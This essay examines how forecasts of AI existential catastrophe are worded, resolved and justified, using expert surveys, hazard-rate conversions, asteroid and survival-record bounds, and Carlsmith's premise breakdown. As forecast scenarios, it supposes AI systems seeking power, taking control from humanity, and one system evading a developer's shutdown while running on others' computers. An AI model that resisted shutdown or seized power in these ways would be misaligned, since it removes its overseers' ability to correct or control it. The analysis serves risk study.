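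The institute found it harder to write a threshold for outcomes that leave people alive. In a later adversarial collaboration, it brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The team first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. After interviewing experts and trying several drafts, they reported struggling to find satisfying resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They kept only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Their advisers on the worried side thought this covered enough, and the forecasts suggested that it captured much of the risk the worried participants saw.

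An online commenter wanted the institute to ask about an outcome this definition did not cover, a takeover in which AI systems control the world's resources and power but people survive. The commenter suggested asking whether the systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. A second condition excluded a handover that people had chosen and would be happy with. It required either that nobody had intended these systems to be humanity's successors, or that the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to keep control or appoint better systems. The team welcomed the suggestion, and the commenter regretted that the definition had to be so complicated.

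Neither condition passes the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant can see what AI systems do, but she would need judgement to decide what they could easily have done. She would also have to know what the people who appointed the systems would think, even if those people were dead or deceived. The commenter's definition is closer than a population count to what many people fear, but much harder to apply.

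### Several causes at once

Suppose an AI system designs a virus, terrorists release it during a war, the war prevents governments from organising a quarantine, and a billion people die. The deaths could count towards separate questions about AI catastrophe, pandemics and war.

One rule is that AI caused the deaths if they would not have happened without it, which lawyers call a but-for test. In the example, the virus and the war also pass this test. The same disaster would then count under all three causes, so a forecaster could not simply add their probabilities, as with overlapping outcomes. Another rule is to assign each disaster to its main cause. The probabilities can then be added, but somebody has to judge which cause was the main one. The but-for test also requires judgement, because even the clairvoyant sees only the future that happens, not the one in which the AI system was never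 built.

A question writer can split the question in two so that the dispute affects only one part. Forecasters first say how likely it is that more than 10% of humans will die within five years from any unusual cause, and then how likely a named panel would be to blame AI if that happened. A count of deaths can settle the first forecast even if nobody can agree about the virus.

Question writers can easily drop the cause clause by accident. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. In a survey afterwards, they asked for the probability of "human extinction" by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply) had arisen by 2070. Hadshar lists the answers as AI extinction risk, and reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their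 forecasts, from 0.225% to 1%. But the later question didn't mention AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the main tournament. A participant who took the words literally could therefore have answered 1% without thinking that AGI made any difference. Most participants probably understood that the question was about AI, but because of the wording we can't tell how much of the rise came from assuming AGI and how much from dropping the cause.

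### What people do about the danger

Rowe and Beard point out that the risk depends partly on what people do about it, so a single overall forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that governments will regulate AI strictly. She gives catastrophe a 1% chance if they do and a 9% chance if they don't, so her overall forecast is 5%. A minister who reads that as the risk without strict regulation will underestimate her 9% figure by almost half. A comment below Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimists may give low forecasts because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology, in which case those forecasts are no argument against restrictions.

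One solution is to forecast what would happen if nobody did anything special about the danger. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that this works for asteroids but not for AI. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. Counting that effort lowers the estimate, but the lower number wouldn't mean that nobody needs to prepare, so the sensible estimate leaves the effort out. AI has no similar baseline, the reader argued, because companies work to make their systems controllable and reliable as part of making a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

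That conclusion is too strong, because a forecaster doesn't need a world without any safety work. She can use a condition that the clairvoyant could check, such as whether the United States has passed a law by 2030 that requires a licence to train the largest AI systems. But comparing the forecasts with and without the law can still mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will turn out to be obviously dangerous. If it does, Congress is 80% likely to pass the law, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If it doesn't, Congress is 10% likely to pass the law, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. A forecaster who knew all these probabilities would give catastrophe a 4.5% chance if the law passes and 2.6% if it doesn't, because Congress passes the law mostly in the dangerous case. Somebody comparing those two forecasts might think that the law raises the risk, even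 though it halves the risk in both cases.

A vague condition can also leave readers unsure what a high answer means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The researchers took a question about extinction from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, which asked people to imagine that development went ahead without obstacles. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the earlier survey. The researchers list the added word as one likely reason, but the audience had also chosen to come to an event about existential risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the earlier group. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the added word.

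### Who resolves the question

Under the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people, there could be survivors to witness the outcome, but they would probably have no statistics office to count the population. The question writer can avoid this problem by having the question resolve as "yes" unless someone shows by a stated date that at least 5,000 people are alive. If people still care about the result, a photograph of a full football stadium would be enough proof.

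The 10% threshold is harder to check in a damaged world. Somebody has to estimate deaths across many countries, some of which may have stopped keeping records. The rules should name a source, such as the United Nations' population estimates, and a replacement in case the United Nations no longer exists. If credible estimates of the death toll run from 8% to 13% of humanity, the judge could use the middle estimate or declare the question void, and the rules should specify which before forecasters answer.

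Resolution can go wrong even when no disaster occurs. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a betting market on what AI researchers will say in the "next" Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series run by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts carried out one round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Between those dates, "next" could have meant the next survey carried out or the next one published. The market resolves as "yes" if the median researcher gives extremely bad outcomes a probability of more than 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the outcome could depend on the words "more than".

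With a cause, a policy condition and a judge, the repaired version of Christiano's sentence is now much longer:

- In 2027 or 2028, a developer tries to shut down an AI system that is running without permission on other people's computers.
- The system is still running a year after the attempt.
- By the end of 2029, at least a million people have died who would have lived without the system's actions, in the opinion of most members of a panel named in advance. If the panel cannot meet, a named university decides.
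- The probability of all this is 5%, allowing for whatever governments and companies do about the danger.

### How wording moves the answers

The AI Impacts surveys show how much difference such details make. In 2023, all respondents answered a question about the long-run impact of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked each respondent one question, chosen at random from three, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

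| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run impact is extremely bad, assuming AI that can do every task | 5% | 38% |

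The question about losing control got the highest median, even though extinction through a failure to control AI can't be more probable than extinction through AI advances in general, which includes it. Each person saw only one of these questions, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any individual's answers. Describing a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share of people answering at least 10% passes one half. Here that share was 47% for AI advances and 51% for losing control. With 1,321 and 661 people in the two groups, a gap of four points could be due to chance. The 100-year limit made a slightly bigger difference, lowering the share from 47% to 41% without moving the median. If the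 limit changes the answers at all, it should lower them, because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out, a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

The format of the question also mattered. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% when they estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment directly with no time limit. We would expect the first figure to be higher, because respondents were told to assume very advanced AI when dividing the 100%, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may have lowered their estimates.

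Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from the survey round of 1,580 researchers published in September 2026. On the question about AI advances that set no time limit, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A headline could truthfully report that the median had doubled in a year, although the mean rose by only about two points. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports that the most optimistic quarter gave 1% or less. The disagreement among researchers is therefore far larger than any effect of wording found so far on these questions.

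Wording has had a much stronger effect on the same surveys' questions about timing. AI Impacts asked some people when unaided AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, and the date for occupations should if anything be earlier. In the round published in 2026, the median researcher gave an even chance of AI doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Portfolio adds that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. These effects matter for extinction questions because an estimate of AI risk by 2100 depends partly on when powerful AI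 is expected.

### Converting between windows

A claim's time window can change when people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade", which would run to 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the window as "this decade". The article also quotes a former colleague of Hubinger's on what might happen "by the end of the decade", which may explain the slip. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then called his figure the chance of destruction by 2030.

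To see how much this changes the claim, we can convert it into a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in one year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h stays the same every year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The probability P of a catastrophe within n years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

and the hazard rate can be recovered from a published probability:

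h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. Over the slightly more than four years from September 2026 to the end of 2030, that rate gives a 4.4% chance. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would require a rate of about 2.4% a year, more than twice as high.

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the century to 2120 converts in the same way. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is five in six, and the hundredth root of that is about 0.9982, so the hazard rate is about 0.18% a year, or about 1.8% over ten years. To compare Ord's figure with forecasts that stop at 2100, we can shorten the window from 100 years to 80, which gives 13.6%. This matches the dates but not the outcomes, because Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

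Dividing the probability by the number of years works well when the probability is small. For Ord's estimate it gives 0.17% a year, close to the true rate of 0.18%, but for a 90% chance over a century it gives 0.9% a year when the true rate is almost 2.3%.

The conversion assumes the danger is the same every year, which is a bad assumption for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humans by three dates, and their medians imply very different patterns for nuclear weapons and AI.

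| Danger | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied yearly rate up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

A constant rate fits the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons fairly well. At a constant rate, their 4% figure for 2100 implies about 0.4% by 2030, close to the 0.5% they gave. The same calculation for AI gives about 0.2% by 2030, some twenty times their actual figure. They expected hardly any danger from AI in the 2020s and much more after 2030.

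Assuming a constant rate also misleads when people are unsure what the rate is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world is dangerous, with a hazard rate of 1% a year, or safe, with a rate of 0.01%. Their probability of catastrophe in the first year is the average, about 0.5%. Extending that average over a century gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. The correct answer is 32%, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the world is safe. After a hundred years without one, they should put the next year's risk at about 0.28%.

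Two of the AI Impacts questions have no time window. Any constant yearly risk above zero adds up to near certainty over a long enough period. A researcher who answers 5% to such a question must therefore believe that the danger will eventually fade, perhaps because people will have learned to control AI or because something else will have ended humanity first.

### Precision and relevance

A question can pass every one of these checks and still not be worth asking. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on whether there will be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. They write that if they agreed with this forecast taken at face value, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global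 priority. They do agree with it under the exam definition, but they think it means little for policy. Good exam results don't show whether AI can replace workers, let alone whether it could endanger humanity.

The exam definition makes the question easier to settle than a definition closer to what people mean by parity would. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of direct effects on society, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, but admit these are harder to define and measure.

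One reply is to use several narrow questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and superforecasters contain many of them. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert estimate was 2030. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants estimated how many large economies a published index of democracy would class as authoritarian in 2040. The experts expected little change overall, but gave roughly a 25% chance that two more large democracies would become authoritarian if AI progress was rapid. The people who compile the index still have to judge what counts as authoritarian, but forecasters can read their method in advance.

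None of these questions alone captures what people mean by parity or by a dangerous loss of freedom, but a set of them can come closer. If AI passed the graduate exams but still couldn't do a day's programming, readers would know that the 96% forecast had been about exams. If it passed the exams, did the programming and replaced large numbers of workers, it would be much harder to dismiss the result as a product of how parity was defined.

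Using several narrow questions to track a broad outcome helps only if they miss different things. Suppose five questions each have a 40% chance of missing the broad outcome when it happens. All five will miss it only about 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 40% of the time if they all fail for the same reason, in which case the last four questions add nothing. For example, five questions that all count deaths would all miss an AI takeover that left everyone alive.

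## Finding a basis for the probability

Two forecasting questions can be equally precise but have answers with very different support. For asteroid impacts, scientists can combine counts of past events with well-tested physics. For AI catastrophe they have neither, and most published figures are judgements. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone how its author arrived at it.

### Asteroids and other events that people can count

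Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that researchers can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, then extrapolate to larger impacts than anyone has observed. Researchers can also use physics, data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

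*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists estimates that asteroids at least 1 km across hit Earth once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across once every 6 million years. The 5 km rate gives a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per century. Between these two sizes, a fivefold increase in diameter makes impacts twelve times rarer. If the pattern continues, asteroids at least 10 km across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, hit Earth roughly every 17 million years.

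The threshold matters here too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an annual probability of about one in a billion for a large impact but doesn't give a size, so we can't tell whether that figure conflicts with the others. None of these figures allows for deflection, and the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether deflection would succeed.

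Including near misses can improve a count of past events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to do this. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no hits. Someone who counted only hits would then conclude that the danger was close to zero, but several close passes in the same century would show that it was higher.

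Counting past events works much less well without physics to support the extrapolation. titotal extrapolates from a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The recorded death tolls span a factor of about a thousand, and the pattern has to hold for a further factor of ten million. If each further tenfold rise made attacks three times rarer than the pattern implies, the estimate would be about 2,000 times too high. Large asteroids obey the same laws of motion as small ones, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect future terrorists to resemble past ones.

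### The human survival record

A list of natural dangers might leave out one that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how high the total risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already survived for at least 200,000 years.

They assume a constant hazard rate for extinction, μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

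If the extinction rate, μ, had been 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−200), which is practically zero, so we can reject that rate. To find an upper bound, we choose how improbable our survival would have to be before we reject a rate, then solve for μ. For a 10% chance of survival, μ is 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. For a one-in-a-million chance, it is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

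| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10% column does not mean that there is a 10% chance of the rate being that high. To work out how probable a rate is, Bayes' rule requires us to know how plausible it was before we looked at the fossils. The genus in the last row survived although most of its species, including the Neanderthals, did not, so its record is better evidence about the end of all humans of any kind than about the end of one species.

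A bound of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% per century. If it is right, natural dangers can account for at most about a tenth of the superforecasters' median estimate of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100.

One objection is that only survivors can examine the record, so any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was. Similarly, someone who interviewed only veterans could badly underestimate how many soldiers had died in a war.

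Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors of a very dangerous past would probably find a short record. Suppose a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years, while the abilities it needs for science appear by chance and take a million years on average. Nearly all such species die out before they can study anything. The few that succeed developed science unusually quickly, so a typical one has survived for only about 1,000 years. If our past had been that dangerous, our record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. Correcting for the bias in this model raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however long science takes to develop on average, and changes the 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

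This answer fails if science can't arrive early. If a species always needs about 200,000 years to develop science, then every species that examines its record will find that it has survived at least that long, so the length of the record is no evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed delay implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. To explain our survival by such luck, we would have to believe that developing science early was even less likely. The pace of cultural change also seems to have varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

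Other species provide a check that depends less on our own survival. Fossil evidence suggests that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 550,000 chance of extinction each year, and that the median species among early humans and their close relatives lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both figures fit the bounds. Very large volcanic eruptions need not be an exception, even though one estimate has them occurring every 17,000 years. The most severe eruption of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

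The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, and they may not hold for natural diseases, which might spread much further now that people fly. But given the bounds, someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

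For newer dangers, estimates quickly come to depend on guesses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the lower end of President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one in three, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. That gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound. But this figure has much weaker support than the bound, because it rests on a politician's recollected judgement and an assumption.

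### Breaking a claim into premises

Analysts often divide an unprecedented event into steps that are easier to think about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) does this for the possibility that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

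| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
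| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes the original numbers as unstable and says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood and what he is thinking about. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

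None of the six probabilities is a measured frequency, but listing them separately lets readers see where they disagree. Somebody who raises the third premise from 40% to 80% and accepts the other five figures gets an overall probability of about 10%. The overall probability also leaves out cases where AI takes power without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

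Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to the danger. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. If they give 90% to steps that deserve 99%, a six-step argument comes out at 53% instead of 94%, and every further step makes the error worse. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true.

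titotal gives an example from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and estimated his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the likeliest mistake was to ignore the connection between the stages. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. His chance at the first stage is 50%. But if he survives it he is probably strong, so his chance at the second is already 82%, and his chance of surviving all six is about 27%.

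Using fewer premises may not help, because one broad premise can hide several steps. Carlsmith also gives a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again produces about 5%. He tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent support. The last premise requires AI systems to seek power, succeed against all of humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. A reader might give this 50% because it sounds like an even bet, without noticing that it combines three steps, which would each need a probability of about 79% to produce 50%.

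There is a further difficulty when people are unsure about each factor. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures, and for each we think it equally likely that the true probability is 10% or 90%. The risk of disaster is then

- 81% if both probabilities are high, which has a one in four chance
- 9% if one is high and one is low, which has a one in two chance
- 1% if both are low, which has a one in four chance.

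The mean is 25%, the same as if we had been certain that each failure had a 50% chance. But the median is only 9%. The ratio of the mean to the median grows as more factors are added. With four such factors, the mean is 6.3% and the median is 0.8%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a charitable fund's essay contest, applies this idea to a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI will cause a catastrophe if somebody invents artificial general intelligence. After modelling the uncertainty in each answer, the author reached a best estimate of about 1.6% and concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

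The effect on the median is real, but the median is not the right probability for a bet. In the example with two failures, a person who had to bet on the disaster without knowing which probabilities were high should use the mean, 25%, because that is how often such bets would be won. The median, 9%, describes what we would most likely find if we could learn the true probabilities. The essay's low figure is therefore a good reason to investigate whether we live in a dangerous world or a safe one, as the essay recommends, but not a good reason to lower a forecast from 18.7% to 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. If the two failures are always both likely or both unlikely, the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

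People can break a risk into the same steps and still disagree about its probability. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza will start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes the laboratory's controls, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues view Bayesian networks more favourably. These are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for every combination, and they can represent connections between steps. But somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and where evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on that person's initial beliefs.

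### Allowing for mistakes in the argument

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound, and that the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

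P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Each part equals the probability of that state of the argument multiplied by the probability of disaster in that state, which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk of disaster is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

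The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only for extreme estimates. If the scientists had calculated a 10% risk, the same allowance for error would hardly change it. The correction also lowers estimates close to certainty. Someone may have an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% certain but accept a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If they would put the risk at 20% without the argument, they should report about 92%.

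A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. The flaw may be in the background theory, in the model of the particular case or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because two pieces of software used different units.

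The survival-record paper also contains a small error. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give 1 in 200 million as the chance of surviving 200,000 years at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, but their formula gives about 1 in 500 million. The error doesn't affect their conclusion.

A more important flaw affected the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year, relying partly on the Earth's survival and ignoring the fact that only survivors can make such an argument. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The original argument had around 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at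 least one mistake.

The weak point of the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They choose one in a thousand, which gives a total of one in a million. Choosing one in a million would give a total of only about 2 in a billion. A mistake in a proof of safety only returns us to the probability we would have assigned without the proof, which might be very small for an exotic disaster with no known mechanism.

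A second argument helps more than a better guess. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is still one in a thousand, the total risk falls from about one in a million to two in a billion. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if some didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays provide a safe test for them. They added that if neutral, stable black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see those stars.

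### Choosing a method

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. They also rated ten methods by how well they use evidence, how well they deal with uncertainty, how easy they are to apply and how useful their results are, and no method did well on all four. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, got the top rating for everything except ease of use, where it got the lowest. An individual's opinion is easy to obtain but got the lowest rating for dealing with uncertainty.

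Beard and colleagues mainly recommend questioning experts in a more structured way. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They think this would improve on the simple surveys common in work on AI. They also want authors to explain their reasoning and state how confident they are, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does by using one set of words for probability and another for confidence. Readers could then at least distinguish a 5% estimate based on strong evidence from one based on a hunch.

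Careful questioning can also show what an expert's refusal to give a number means. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. After this, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always prevent it. Other people could examine this claim about governments and hospitals. However, structured questioning can't create missing evidence. Experts in a study of future sea levels followed a careful procedure and remained extremely uncertain about the main question.

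Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, replies that decision-makers are often less interested in the number than in what they can learn from the analysis behind it. He warns that quick estimates make flaws easy to overlook, while good analysis takes much more work and may still go unused. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept his point that easier methods tend to be less rigorous, but think researchers could easily improve both ease and rigor. Carlsmith's report supports Baum's emphasis on the analysis. Its 5% estimate was soon out of date, but people can still use its premises to explain why they disagree.

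### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger criticism of the numbers for AI. They say a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving the figure from a reliable theory, or offering a personal judgement. They argue that the first two are unavailable for AI, and that a personal judgement is therefore a guess.

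People have suggested several reference classes for extinction through AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. Insurers' estimates of accident risk may vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, but that is good enough to set a price. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but forecasters could compare an exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other treaties. They regard extinction through AI as far more unusual than a car accident or a eurozone exit.

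Theory is not a much better basis for the probability. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. These estimates don't address whether people would lose control of the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them much less secure than the physics of asteroids. They conclude that subjective probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%, and participants' written explanations contained speculation instead of the quantitative models one might have hoped for.

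A survey result reported by titotal supports this criticism, at least for the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to give the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more, but people with good evidence about a risk would not change their estimates so much for either reason.

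According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They largely agree, but they think the existing estimates of AI risk are unreliable and lack justification, and that governments in particular should not rely on them.

Alexander has also argued that a made-up number can be better than none. In titotal's example, people who don't know Tanzania's population still know enough to place it between about 10,000 and a billion, and an estimate uses that knowledge. titotal accepts this but thinks extinction is different, because no similar knowledge sets a lower limit on a small probability. A guess can therefore be wrong by a much larger factor.

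Modesty doesn't provide a basis either, because not knowing how something works is no reason to think it has a 5% chance of happening. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

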